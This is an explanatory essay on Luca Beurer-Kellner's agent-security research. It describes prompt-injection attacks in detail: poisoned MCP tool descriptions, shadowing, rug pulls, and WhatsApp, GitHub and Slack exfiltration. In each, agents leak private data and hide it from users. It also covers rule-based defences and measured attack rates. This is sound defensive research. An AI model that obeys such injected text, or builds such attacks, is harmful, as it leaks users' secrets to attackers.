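# Luca Beurer-Kellner's case for securing AI agents by system design

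## Beurer-Kellner's work and the problem of prompt injection

Luca Beurer-Kellner is a computer scientist who works on the security of AI agents. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps by calling tools, which are functions such as reading a file or sending an email. In the spring of 2025, he and his colleagues at Invariant Labs, a security company in Zurich, published a series of attacks on agents. In each one, text that the agent read during ordinary work led it to leak private data to an attacker. He concluded that developers must build part of an agent's security into the system around the model.

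Beurer-Kellner argues that training cannot by itself make an agent secure. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), which he wrote with Marco Milanta, grants that training creates some guardrails and calls for measures at the system level "complementing model-level safeguards". A model-level defence is training or prompting meant to make the model itself resist malicious text. A system-level defence is a control outside the model, either a fixed rule or a detector that can make mistakes. A newer model that falls for fewer attacks would refute his position only if it resisted them so reliably that the remaining failures no longer mattered for the job at hand.

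### Career and main texts

Beurer-Kellner worked on programming languages before he turned to agents. During his doctorate at ETH Zurich's SRI Lab, he created LMQL, a query language for language models, which he describes on his website as a way of using them safely and efficiently. An LMQL programmer writes a prompt as a small program and can add constraints on the output, which the software enforces while the model generates text. His later security work similarly uses ordinary code to guarantee properties that developers would otherwise have to ask the model for.

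Invariant Labs announced in August 2024 that it had become an official ETH spin-off (*ETH Spin-Off*, 2024). The company's team page lists Marc Fischer as chief executive and Beurer-Kellner as chief technology officer. Snyk, which sells security tools to software developers, announced on 24 June 2025 that it had acquired Invariant Labs (Snyk, 2025). Beurer-Kellner's most recent listed affiliation is Snyk in Switzerland, given without a job title in *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026), a paper for a workshop in The Hague in November 2026.

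His main texts on agent security date from 2024 to 2026. AgentDojo, a test environment for attacks and defences, and a workshop paper on formal guarantees for agents appeared in 2024. The post on tool poisoning followed on 1 April 2025, the WhatsApp post on 7 April, the GitHub post on 26 May, and a paper on design patterns, with thirteen co-authors, in June. Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) dates Invariant's method for finding dangerous sequences of tool calls to 29 July. Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' *Skill-Inject* (2026), which measures attacks through the instruction files that agents load, appeared in February 2026. The first version of the Trojan Hippo work, on attacks that lie dormant in an agent's memory, followed in May. The record is mainly written and nearly all of it has several authors, so he shares most of the positions in it with others.

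### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

An agent works in a loop. The software around the model combines the developer's standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request into one text. The model responds with either an answer or a tool call, which names a tool and the values to pass to it. If the model calls a tool, the software runs it, adds the output to the text and returns the full text to the model, which then picks the next step. The text the model receives at each step is its context.

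Prompt injection is an attack in which text that a model processes makes it depart from its intended behaviour. In direct injection, the user supplies the malicious text. In indirect injection, the text comes from third-party data, such as a web page, an incoming email or a bug report, and the user is the victim. Indirect injection is the kind that matters for agents, because much of their work involves fetching other people's text.

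The attack works because the model receives instructions and data as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The software marks which text came from the user and which from a tool, but the markers are tokens in the same sequence, and only training leads the model to give some text more authority than the rest. Databases once had a similar weakness, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers largely fixed it by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as code, but language models have no separate channel for data.

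Das and colleagues describe the result as a "confused deputy" problem. The agent acts with the user's credentials and authority, and it mixes up the channel for the user's requests with the channel for retrieved content. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote more bluntly in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* that language models "trust anything that can send them convincing sounding tokens". That slightly overstates the problem, since training has some effect, as one of Beurer-Kellner's own experiments suggests.

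The Model Context Protocol (MCP) created a new route for prompt injection. MCP is an open standard through which servers offer tools and data to agents. As Willison points out, a "server" here is usually a small program on the user's own computer. The "client" is the application the user works in, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) explains that when a client connects, it requests a list of tools and the server returns a description of each one. The client then places those descriptions in the model's context to tell the model which tools it can call. The server's author has therefore put text in the model's context before anyone has used a tool.

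### The tool poisoning experiments

Tool poisoning is indirect prompt injection placed in a tool's description. Beurer-Kellner and Fischer introduced the term in Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) and demonstrated the attack with a simple tool that added two numbers. The tool also accepted a free-text side note. Its description began with an ordinary line about addition, followed by instructions for the model to read certain files on the user's machine, copy their contents into the side note, and keep the user's attention on the arithmetic.

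They connected this tool to Cursor, whose agent can read local files. When the user asks for a sum, the data moves like this:

1. The model, with the full description in its context, opens Cursor's MCP configuration file and an SSH key, a credential for logging in to other machines.
2. The contents of both enter the model's context.
3. The model calls the addition tool, passing the two numbers and, as the side note, the contents of the files.
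4. The call delivers all of it to the malicious server, which returns the correct sum.

The configuration file is a good prize in its own right, because it often holds the credentials for the user's other MCP servers.

The user saw almost none of this. The reply was about mathematics. Cursor did ask for confirmation before running the tool, but the dialog showed a simplified tool name, and even the expanded view did not show the stolen key. The user could refuse, but had no information on which to base that decision.

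A malicious program already running on someone's computer can usually read that person's files without a language model, so the model adds little to the danger of a malicious server installed locally. Beurer-Kellner more or less accepted this a few days later. Commenting online as lbeurerkellner, in a discussion of *The “S” in MCP Stands for Security*, he wrote that package managers should vet local servers, that remote ones are harder to verify, and that the real problem was indirect prompt injection, not how to isolate servers from one another. A remote server, or one that the user has locked in a sandbox, has no access to the SSH key, but the agent does, and the server can exploit that access by putting instructions to the agent in its tool description.

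The second experiment shows this more clearly, because the malicious tool never runs. Beurer-Kellner and Fischer connected Cursor to two servers, a trusted one that could send email and a malicious one that again offered an addition tool. This time the addition tool's description contained a false claim that, for technical reasons, the email tool had to send all messages to a particular address. When the user asked the agent to email a named person, it sent the email to the attacker instead. Invariant Labs called this shadowing. It works because the client puts the tool descriptions from every server into one context, where text about one tool can change how the model uses another. The changed recipient appeared only in the arguments of the email tool call.

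In a rug pull, a server presents a harmless description, obtains the user's approval, and later swaps in a different description, so even a user who reads every description before approving a server is vulnerable. Invariant Labs compared this to a known problem with public code repositories, where an attacker can upload a package and later add harmful code to it. Combined with shadowing, a rug pull lets a malicious server redirect an agent while the log that the user reads contains only trusted tools.

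Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), again by Beurer-Kellner and Fischer, combined these elements in one attack. The agent had access to the user's WhatsApp account through a trusted server and was also connected to a second server that offered a fact of the day. The second server supplied an innocent description on its first launch, but on its second it supplied one that redirected the agent's WhatsApp messages to the attacker's number and attached the user's earlier chats, provided the agent had already listed those chats. WhatsApp's encryption did not prevent this, since the agent was sending the attacker an ordinary message. Cursor displayed the outgoing message for approval, but a long run of spaces pushed the stolen text off the right-hand edge of the box, leaving a short greeting visible. Sandboxing the malicious server would not have helped either, because the attack needed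 only its description.

Two days later they added a version with no malicious server. The attacker sent the victim a WhatsApp message, which reached the model when the agent listed recent chats. The text from the first experiment failed, so Beurer-Kellner and Fischer rewrote it to imitate the end of a message record, so that what followed would appear to be outside the message. The agent then leaked the user's contacts. They found this route slightly harder than a poisoned description and offered two possible reasons. Tool outputs are less prominent in the context, and developers may have trained the model to rank them below other instructions, a technique known as the instruction hierarchy. If the second reason is right, training made the attack harder without preventing it, which fits the "complementing" version of Beurer-Kellner's thesis.

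All of this is evidence that the attacks can work, but it gives little indication of how often they do. The April posts describe successful demonstrations in Cursor as it stood that month, and give no success rates or comparison across models. To support his thesis as he states it, Beurer-Kellner mostly needs to show that the attacks are possible. Anyone deciding how much to spend on a defence would also want to know the success rates.

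### The fixes he proposed in April 2025

Invariant Labs recommended three changes to clients. They should show users the full tool descriptions and make clear which parts reach the model. They should also pin the version of each server and its tools, for instance by storing a checksum, a short code computed from the description that no longer matches if the text is altered. Finally, they should enforce stricter boundaries and controls on the flow of data between servers, for which the post suggested the company's own products. Because of that commercial interest, the remedy deserves more scrutiny than the attacks, which other people can try.

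Beurer-Kellner also suggested a more basic change, in which future protocols might define what a tool can do in a structured form instead of free text, because deterministic guardrails are better than relying on a model's reading of natural language. He raised the idea of an equivalent to the cross-origin policies in web browsers, which stop one website's code from reading another site's data, and he urged developers to treat tool descriptions as potentially hostile input.

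Pinning is the easiest of these to defend. It prevents the rug pull almost completely, and Willison agreed that clients can stop that attack by showing users the original description and alerting them to any change. Pinning doesn't protect against a description that was already malicious when the user approved it. Making descriptions visible helps with that, but only if people read them, and few will read the description of a tool as simple as a calculator.

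*Poison everywhere*, a later paper from the security company CyberArk, reports that an attacker can put malicious text in parts of a tool beyond its description. The text can go anywhere in the tool's schema (the full declaration of its name, inputs and other fields) or in its output, where a scan of the declaration will not find it. This complicates the case for structured capabilities, because structure helps to the extent that it leaves no field in which a stranger can write prose for the model, and a tool that fetches messages has to return prose.

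The WhatsApp message is the hardest case for the April list. The user installed nothing malicious, so there was no poisoned description to display and no changed version to detect. A boundary between servers would not have stopped it either, because the attacker's text came in and the contacts went out through the same trusted server. Blocking the attack would require limits on what the agent may send, and to whom, after it reads a message from someone the user has no reason to trust.

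## Why he thinks a better-trained model is not enough

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) sorts agent defenses into those that work in the model, through the user, or in the surrounding system. This scheme is the group's work, and Beurer-Kellner's name comes first because the fourteen authors are listed alphabetically.

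Model-level defences include prompts that tell the model to ignore instructions in data, and adversarial training, in which developers show the model malicious inputs until it learns to reject them. The group accepts that these defences give some protection, but no guarantee.

User-level defences ask a person to confirm sensitive actions. They work well in theory, but they slow the agent down, and tired or overloaded people approve things they shouldn't (approval fatigue). The security vendor Penligent cites Anthropic's finding that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests are presumably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but someone who approves nearly every request has little reason to read the next one closely. Even a careful reader can miss an attack if the dialog hides the stolen text, as Cursor's did.

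The group counts both filters and isolation as system-level defences, meaning defences that sit outside the model. Filters look for attacks in the model's inputs or outputs, often with the help of another language model. Isolation limits what the agent can do while it handles untrusted text. For instance, the agent may commit in advance to the tools a task needs, and the software then disables the rest. A filter forces the attacker to fool two systems instead of one, but it can still miss an attack, so a defence is not necessarily reliable just because it is system-level.

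The group points out that computer vision researchers have spent over a decade on adversarial examples (inputs crafted to make a model err) without solving the problem. They infer that a language model immune to injection would be extremely hard to build, but that it may be possible to build a secure system around a vulnerable model, which they hope to do through isolation. The history of computer vision is a reason for pessimism about training, though it can't prove that the problem will stay unsolved for language models.

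### The argument in four premises

Beurer-Kellner's argument, put together from his comments, posts and papers, has four premises:

1. Text from every source meets in one context, so isolating the servers' code does not keep their instructions apart.
2. Training and detectors work on a best-effort basis, while attackers can choose new inputs.
3. What counts as a breach depends on the deployment, which general training cannot anticipate.
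4. An attack needs no malicious tool, because trusted tools are enough.

If all four hold, some of an agent's security has to come from outside the model.

In April 2025, Beurer-Kellner, writing as lbeurerkellner on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, set out the premise about shared context that the shadowing attack illustrates. A commenter replied that the model should then learn to distinguish strictly between the user's instructions and outside text, which it must never obey. Beurer-Kellner answered with the example of a user who asks an agent to install a software library. The agent has to read and follow the library's documentation, so it would be useless if it never treated outside text as instructions.

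The commenter reasonably replied that documentation tells the reader how to reach a goal, and that the agent can check whether a step serves the user's goal. Unpacking an archive serves the installation, while searching the disk for Bitcoin wallets and uploading them does not. This shows that an agent can in principle use outside text without obeying it. But the model has to make that judgement with the attacker's text in its context. The exchange doesn't settle how good training can make models at this.

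### Best effort against a chosen attack

In *AI Agents with Formal Security Guarantees*, Balunović, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2024) argue that defenses built from known injections tend to fail on attacks unlike those injections. This applies whether developers use the injections to improve the prompt, retrain the model or train a separate classifier. They cite injections written in hidden Unicode characters, which earlier detectors had not been trained on, and automated methods that search for text that a detector will fail to flag.

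They illustrated this with an agent that reads customer feedback from a spreadsheet and sends its user a summary on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Although the agent writes only to its own user, its messages can leak data because Slack by default fetches a preview of any link in them. An attacker can submit feedback containing an instruction to include a link with the spreadsheet's contents encoded in the address. When Slack fetches the preview, it sends those contents to the attacker's server. Balunović and colleagues confirmed the leak in two widely used agent systems, whose providers then fixed it.

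They then ran an existing injection detector over five rows of feedback. It flagged a harmless row in which a customer praised the product and mentioned a token, with a score of 0.99, and passed the row that contained the attack, with a score of 0.59 for "safe". It classified the other three correctly. Five rows that the researchers picked can illustrate how a detector fails, but they can't support an error rate. If the score measures the detector's confidence in its label, the miss was also narrow, and a stricter threshold would have caught the attack without flagging any of the three rows it classified correctly. The attacker could then have reworded the request, as the premise holds, but the researchers did not test this.

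Much useful security is also "best-effort". People keep using spam filters even though the filters miss some spam. Another commenter in the April thread argued that training can lower the probability of a bad output but never reduce it to zero. That is true of how these models generate text, but the probability could still be too small to matter. Whether it is that small has to be measured, and can't be settled by the argument about training data or by the five rows.

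### The GitHub attack

Invariant Labs' demonstration of May 2025 is the main evidence that trusted tools are enough. GitHub hosts software projects in repositories, which can be public or private, and anyone can post a bug report, called an issue, on a public one. Marco Milanta and Beurer-Kellner set up a demonstration account with a public repository, a simple Pacman game, and several private ones. They connected the account to Claude Desktop through GitHub's official MCP server and used Claude 4 Opus, which Invariant Labs described as a very recent and highly aligned model. The attack went as follows:

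1. The attacker posts an issue on the public repository. It asks for more recognition of the project's author and, as DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* recounts, adds that the author does not care about privacy.
2. The user asks the agent to look at the open issues in that repository.
3. The agent fetches the issues, and the attacker's text enters its context.
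4. The agent reads the user's private repositories, as the issue requested.
5. The agent opens a pull request, a proposed change to the code, on the public repository and puts what it found there, where anyone can read it.

The pull request contained the names of private repositories, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary. Each tool worked as GitHub had designed it, whereas tool poisoning relies on an altered tool description.

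Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm every tool call by default, so the user must have turned these requests off or approved each one without noticing the problem. Invariant Labs wrote that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching, but gave no figure. DevClass agreed that careful checking would prevent the attack and added that it becomes a burden for people who use agents heavily.

Like the detector test, this shows that a failure can happen but does not measure how often. Invariant Labs wrote that the vulnerability affects any agent that uses the GitHub server, whatever the model, but its experiments focused on a single client. The agent has the same access with every model, but the chance that the model follows the malicious instructions varies.

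The demonstration fits the premise about trusted tools well, but the premise about deployments less well. Invariant Labs argued that an agent's security depends on its environment, and that general training cannot anticipate every organisation's requirements. This is plausible, because copying text from a private repository to a public one is a leak in one company and a planned release in another. But nobody needs special knowledge of an organisation to see that a stranger's bug report is a bad reason to publish someone's salary. Claude 4 Opus failed at ordinary judgement here, and better training might well improve that. A developer can also write local rules into the model's instructions, so the model does not have to infer them. The model may still break those rules after it reads an attack, which is again a problem of reliability.

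### Was the access token to blame?

Many programmers who read the post thought it described a configuration mistake. flyingpenguin's *RBAC in a Bunny Costume* is the harshest version of this view. According to flyingpenguin, the attack works only if the user grants access to everything and then disables the security prompts or clicks through them unread. An agent reaches GitHub with an access token, a credential that determines what its holder may do. GitHub has offered tokens limited to chosen repositories for years, so on this view the user can solve the problem by picking the right token.

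In the demonstration, the agent could not have read the private repositories if its token had covered only the Pacman repository. Replying for Invariant Labs in the Hacker News discussion of the attack, Beurer-Kellner agreed that over-broad tokens were one of the issues. He added that people want general agents without having to grant access one repository at a time, so they give them broad tokens and trust the model.

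Others in the discussion supported him. One commenter could imagine a user facing 20 or 30 permissions, giving up, and creating a token with access to everything, and another replied that this had happened to them. A third had opened a second GitHub account just to confine Google's coding agent Jules, and someone then pointed out a setting that did the same job. Even if users are partly to blame, a risk remains when people can't find a good control or find it too daunting to use.

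Narrow tokens also don't help when the job needs both repositories. A developer who maintains a public program and a private extension to it may want one agent to work on both. A token can grant access to both repositories, but it can't prevent the agent from passing information from the private one to the public one. Invariant Labs proposed a rule that would limit the agent to one repository per session. That rule would also block this job, but it would let the user switch repositories between sessions without a new token.

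Beurer-Kellner's critics also propose a control outside the model, so the two sides largely agree that better training is not enough. flyingpenguin disputes the attack's novelty, its severity and the need to buy anything, but none of these objections supports relying on training.

Invariant Labs' claim that GitHub could not fix the problem alone through changes to its server is less convincing. One commenter thought the server should refuse to mix private and public repositories. Another objected that these are separate tool calls, so the server cannot link them. But every step of this attack passed through GitHub's server, which could in principle record that a session had read private data and then block that session from writing to a public page. The claim is more convincing for an attack that spans services, such as one that reads private email and publishes it on GitHub, because neither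 service would handle the whole sequence.

GitHub later added secret scanning, which searches text for strings that look like credentials. That helps against an attacker who wants keys or passwords, but it would have missed everything in the May demonstration, since a salary or a plan to emigrate has no fixed format.

Invariant Labs had a commercial interest in the vulnerability. It called the flaw "critical" and recommended its own products as the remedy, which flyingpenguin objected to. DevClass noted that those products are not a complete fix. The conflict of interest is a good reason to discount the word "critical" and to compare the products with a free token setting. It casts less doubt on the attack itself, because Invariant Labs published the malicious issue and the full record of the agent's session for readers to check.

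### How well newer models resist

Claude 4 Opus is now an old model, and developers have since published measurements that the 2024 and 2025 demonstrations did not include. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against several models released in 2026. In the rows marked "adaptive", the attacker adjusts the attack to the model's responses.

| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded | Reported by |
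| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Constrained coding environment, no safeguards | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive | 200 per scenario | 2.09% | Digital Applied (2026) |
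| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive | 200 per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct injection by an automated attacker | Rate per attempt | about 0.05% | TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect injection | Rate per attempt | 3.77% | TechRepublic |

These numbers end in August 2026. Newer models may do better, including GPT-6.2 Astra and the Claude models that Mowshowitz reviewed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

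Training has clearly helped, at least in coding, where Fable 5's rate is about a fifth of Opus 4.8's. But progress has been uneven. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, had the best result yet on an outside benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. On coding and computer-use tests, however, Anthropic reported that it scored between Opus 4.8 and an earlier model, Mythos Preview. Outside researchers quoted in Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* described Mythos 5 and its safeguards as less effective at blocking injections, and complained that Anthropic had put the bad news under a reassuring headline. Both accounts can be true if the researchers were comparing Mythos 5 with Mythos Preview.

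The setting can matter more than the model. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in the coding environment, but when it operated a graphical interface, most of them succeeded given enough tries. A company that lets the agent use a browser learns very little about its own risk from the coding result alone. Indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at roughly 75 times the rate of direct ones, although the two tests used different attacks, so the ratio is only a rough guide. The GitHub attack used indirect injection.

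A low rate means less when the attacker can retry. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent of one another, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

At a success rate of 3.77% per attempt, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 18 attempts and a 98% chance in 100. It therefore matters whether a published rate covers a single attempt or a series of them. If Fable 5's 0.41% were a rate per attempt, 200 independent attempts would succeed at least once 56% of the time. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, it already accounts for retries, and the model is far more robust.

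The independence assumption is too pessimistic in at least one case. For Opus 4.6, with a single-attempt rate of 17.8%, the formula predicts a success rate of about 79% after eight attempts. In the test, reaching that rate took 200 attempts. Presumably some scenarios were easy to attack and others resisted almost every attempt, so a failed attempt was a sign that the next would fail too. Extrapolating from a single-attempt rate can therefore greatly overstate the danger to any one target.

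A low success rate per agent doesn't stop an attacker who doesn't care which targets are compromised. If the same text reaches 10,000 agents and each has a 3.77% chance of following it, the expected number of successes is 377, whether or not the outcomes are independent. TechRepublic cautions that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a production breach, so the rate in real use could be quite different. An average rate also doesn't account for attackers testing their text in advance. A commenter on the GitHub attack pointed out that most agents run on a few flagship models and each conversation starts afresh, so an attacker can test hundreds of variants in private and send out only the one that works.

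OpenAI has reached a similar view of the limits of training. It said that prompt injection, much like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). So the premise that training is a best effort still holds, but training now works well enough to change some decisions. The model's own resistance may now be enough protection for a coding agent that works in a constrained environment on a project with no secrets. It is not enough for an agent that operates a browser while logged in to its user's email and bank account, if more than half of the test attacks eventually succeed with the safeguards on.

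## The controls he proposes over data flow and tools

For an agent like that, the alternative is to limit what it can do after it reads a stranger's text. In 2024, before he published any of the attacks on MCP, Beurer-Kellner proposed such a control with Balunović, Marc Fischer and Martin Vechev. Their security analyser is a program that checks each tool call against written rules before the call runs. The paper lists Balunović and Beurer-Kellner as equal contributors.

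### How the analyser applies a rule

The analyser works on the trace, the ordered record of a session:

$$t=(t_1,t_2,\dots,t_n)$$

Each element of the trace is a user message, an agent message, a tool call or a tool output. A tool call enters the trace when the agent announces it, before it runs, so the analyser can still stop it.

A rule is a pair (*V*, *C*). *V* is a set of variables, which work like blanks that elements of the trace can fill, and *C* is a set of conditions on them. The rule applies if some assignment *f* of trace elements to the variables makes every condition true:

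$$c(f(v_1),\dots,f(v_k))=1\quad\text{for every } c\in C$$

When a rule applies, the analyser raises an error.

The flow operator, *a* → *b*, is the condition that matters most for leaks. It holds if *a* comes before *b* in the trace. In a typical rule, *a* is a source (a tool output that brings in private data) and *b* is a sink (a tool call that can send data to outsiders). The analyser tries every pair. A trace of 200 elements has 19,900 ordered pairs, which a computer can check almost instantly.

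### The spreadsheet and the Slack message

In the Slack leak, an attacker used a customer feedback form to make an agent put a spreadsheet's contents into a link. The trace looks like this:

1. The user asks for a Slack message that summarises the five most negative comments.
2. The agent calls the tool that reads the spreadsheet.
3. The tool returns the rows, including the attacker's.
4. The agent calls a model to summarise them.
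5. The summary comes back with the attacker's link in it.
6. The agent calls the Slack tool, with link previews switched on.

The rule against this leak has two variables, *out* and *call*, and three conditions. *Out* must be the output of a tool that reads Google Sheets or Google Docs, *call* must send a Slack message with previews on, and *out* → *call* must hold. Steps 3 and 6 satisfy all three, so the analyser raises an error at step 6. Slack never receives the message or fetches the link.

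By then the agent had already followed the attacker's injected instructions and put the data in the link. The rule's conditions don't depend on the wording of the feedback, so rewording it doesn't help the attacker. For the same reason, the rule would block this message even if every customer had written in good faith.

That does little harm here. *Agents with Formal Security Guarantees* (Invariant Labs, 2024) explains that a developer can pass the error back to the agent or ask a person to confirm the action. An agent that receives the error can send the summary again with previews off, which the rule allows. The rule prevents the automatic leak, but the message might still contain the attacker's link, and a user who clicked it would send the data to the attacker's server.

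### One repository per session

Invariant Labs later offered rules of this kind in Guardrails, an open-source package that sits between an application and its AI provider. One example rule supplied with the package flags any email the agent sends after opening a website.

The rule that Invariant Labs proposed after the GitHub attack compares pairs of calls to GitHub tools. It raises an error if the later call names a different repository, or a different owner, from the earlier one. Applied to the attack, it works as follows:

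| Tool call | Repository | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| List the open issues | Pacman (public) | Allowed, since there is no earlier call |
| Read the user's files | A private repository | Blocked, since the repository has changed |
| Open a pull request | Pacman (public) | Allowed, but the agent has no private files to publish |

The private files never enter the model's context. In the original leak, the attacker also obtained the names of private repositories, and the rule might not prevent that. If the agent can list the user's repositories with a tool that takes no repository name, and the rule doesn't cover that tool, the names could still end up in the pull request.

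Invariant Labs wrote that the rule keeps "full functionality within authorized boundaries". But the rule treats public and private repositories alike, so it blocks more than the job on a public program and its private extension. It also stops an agent from comparing a bug in two public projects or copying a fix from a public library into the program that uses it. Neither job puts a secret at risk, but to allow them safely, the software would have to check which repositories are private.

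The rule also misses leaks within one repository. A public project can contain material that only its maintainers can read, such as reports of unfixed security holes. An attacker could file an issue that tells the agent to quote such a report in a public comment. Every call would name the same repository, so the rule would never apply. The rule would also miss an agent that reads a key from the user's disk and posts it to the Pacman page, because only the second action involves GitHub.

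GitHub has since built a control that deals with some of these cases. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes one setting that limits an agent to chosen repositories and another that hides content below a chosen level of trust. With the second setting at "approved", a stranger's issue would not reach the agent. This stops the attack earlier than the Guardrails rule does, but it also prevents the agent from helping with bug reports from strangers, which make up much of the work on a popular project.

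### What the guarantee covers

Balunović and colleagues promise strict guarantees whatever data the agent retrieves, even if it contains a new kind of injection. This holds for the Slack rule because its conditions concern the name of a tool, one of its settings and the order of events, and nothing an attacker types into a feedback form can change how the analyser evaluates them. But the guarantee is only that the agent will not break the rules somebody has written for it, so an agent with no rules is secure by the paper's definition.

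Two rules printed in the paper show how easily a policy can go wrong. The first is meant to stop an agent from sending email after it has read a document containing personal information, unless the recipient owns the document. But its last condition requires the recipient and the owner to be the same, so the rule would block the permitted emails and allow the forbidden ones. The second is meant to stop the agent from running a risky kind of code after it visits an untrusted website, but its address pattern, on the usual reading, matches the trusted site. These are probably slips in a short workshop paper, and a quick test would catch them, but the analyser would have enforced both rules as written.

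The guarantee also covers only actions that appear in the trace. If an agent runs a script that reads a file and uploads it, the trace contains a single tool call, and a rule triggered by a read followed by a send does not apply. An agent with long-term memory can read a document on Monday and send a message on Tuesday, and a trace that begins on Tuesday does not include the read. Balunović and colleagues left multi-agent systems, where data can branch and loop, to future work.

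If the trace is complete, a rule about the order of tool calls catches every flow of information between the tools it names, because data can't influence an action that came before it. But such a rule also flags many flows that never happened. For example, an agent breaks the Slack rule if it reads customer feedback in the morning and posts the lunch menu to Slack in the same session with previews on. The paper's evidence is a handful of case studies, which don't measure how much ordinary work such rules would interrupt.

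Costa, Köpf and colleagues, in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, study a finer method called dynamic taint tracking. The software labels each piece of data and passes the label on to whatever the program computes from it. In an ordinary program, the lunch menu would not get the spreadsheet's label, because nothing in the menu came from the spreadsheet. With a language model, anything in the context may have influenced the next word, so the menu inherits the label unless the system keeps the spreadsheet out of the context in which the model writes the menu.

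Some rules also depend on detectors. A condition can call any Python function, and the analyser comes with detectors for personal information, secrets, unsafe code and harmful content. One of the paper's rules blocks an upload to GitHub if a file contains text formatted like an OpenAI key, which starts with "sk-". An attacker could inject an instruction to encode the key first, as the Slack attacker did with the spreadsheet, and the pattern would no longer match. The strict guarantee therefore holds for rules about tools, settings and order, but not for rules about content, which rely on the kind of best-effort detection that the analyser was meant to replace.

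### Finding toxic flows before use

Anyone who writes such rules has to know which sequences of tool calls are dangerous. In a July 2025 post, Beurer-Kellner, Milanta and Fischer announced toxic flow analysis, a method for finding these sequences before the agent runs (Invariant Labs, 2025).

The method first labels each tool by how far to trust the text it brings in, how sensitive its data is, and whether it can send data out. The software then builds a graph of the possible sequences of tool uses and identifies and scores toxic flows, which are sequences that would breach security if an attacker steered the agent through them. On GitHub's server, the tool that lists issues brings in untrusted text, the tool that reads files can return private data, and the tool that opens pull requests can publish. The May attack used these tools in that order, and Invariant Labs reports that it found the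 attack with its analyser. The announcement contains no formula for the score and no count of correct and false warnings.

Beurer-Kellner and his co-authors justify the method by citing the number of possible tool combinations. An agent may use or not use each of its tools, so *n* tools give 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations, including the one with no tools. With 20 tools, there are 1,048,576 combinations.

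An analyst can examine the full set of tools instead of reviewing a million combinations, which nobody could do by hand, because a dangerous path that exists with a few tools still exists when the agent has more. The GitHub attack needs three kinds of tool, and 20 tools contain only 1,140 groups of three. Good labels reduce the work further, because the analyst can start by checking whether the agent has at least one tool of each kind. Choosing the right labels is harder, because they can depend on how the agent uses each tool. For example, the same tool can fetch a public file from the Pacman repository or a file that contains the user's salary. The method can also use data recorded while agents run, which may help with labeling.

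Toxic flow analysis warns about a configuration but doesn't stop any tool call. Invariant Labs released it as a preview in MCP-scan, a program that finds the agents and MCP servers on a computer and checks them for known problems. A user who gets a warning can disconnect a server, write a Guardrails rule or ignore the warning. Guardrails acts later, during a session, and can block the call that would complete a leak.

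An early warning lets the user act before any data is at risk, but it is based on what an agent could do, and many useful agents could do something dangerous. An assistant that reads incoming email, searches old messages and writes replies has a toxic flow by design. Its owner probably can't remove any of those tools, so the owner needs a rule about when the agent may use them together.

### Scanning agent skills

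In early 2026, Beurer-Kellner and his colleagues at Snyk used the MCP-scan engine to scan agent skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and code that teach an agent a task. Many of them come from ClawHub, a marketplace for users of the personal assistant OpenClaw. According to Snyk (2026), anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish there without a security review.

Snyk's ToxicSkills study, published on 5 February, covered 3,984 skills. Its scanner combined fixed rules with language models acting as judges, and people then reviewed skills it had flagged. The table also includes a result on credentials from a companion study.

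| Finding | Skills | Share of 3,984 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A flaw of any severity | 1,467 | 36.82% |
| A critical flaw | 534 | 13.4% |
| Careless handling of credentials | 283 | 7.1% |
| Malicious, confirmed by a person | 76 | 1.9% |

The headline of the February post wrongly describes the 1,467 flawed skills as malicious payloads. It also reports prompt injection in 36% of skills, but the study found it in 2.6% of those on ClawHub.

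*Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and four colleagues (2026), gives a more careful account. It reports that 0.7% of skills on ClawHub have passwords or keys written into them, compared with the 10.9% reported in February. The February figure may be a copying error, because it is identical to the one for suspicious downloads.

The companion study, Snyk's *280+ Leaky Skills* (2026), came out the same day. Snyk credits the finding to Beurer-Kellner, whom it calls a Staff Senior Engineer, and his colleague Hemang Sarkar. The 283 skills tell the agent to handle secrets in ways that expose them, though they are not malware. For example, buy-anything has the agent ask for the user's card number and security code and put both into a command. The digits then remain in the model's context and in the logs, where a later injection could expose them. Snyk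 recommends designing skills so that the agent never has the secret. The study's 7.1% figure matches the ToxicSkills figure for credential handling, so it probably describes one category of the same scan and adds little independent evidence.

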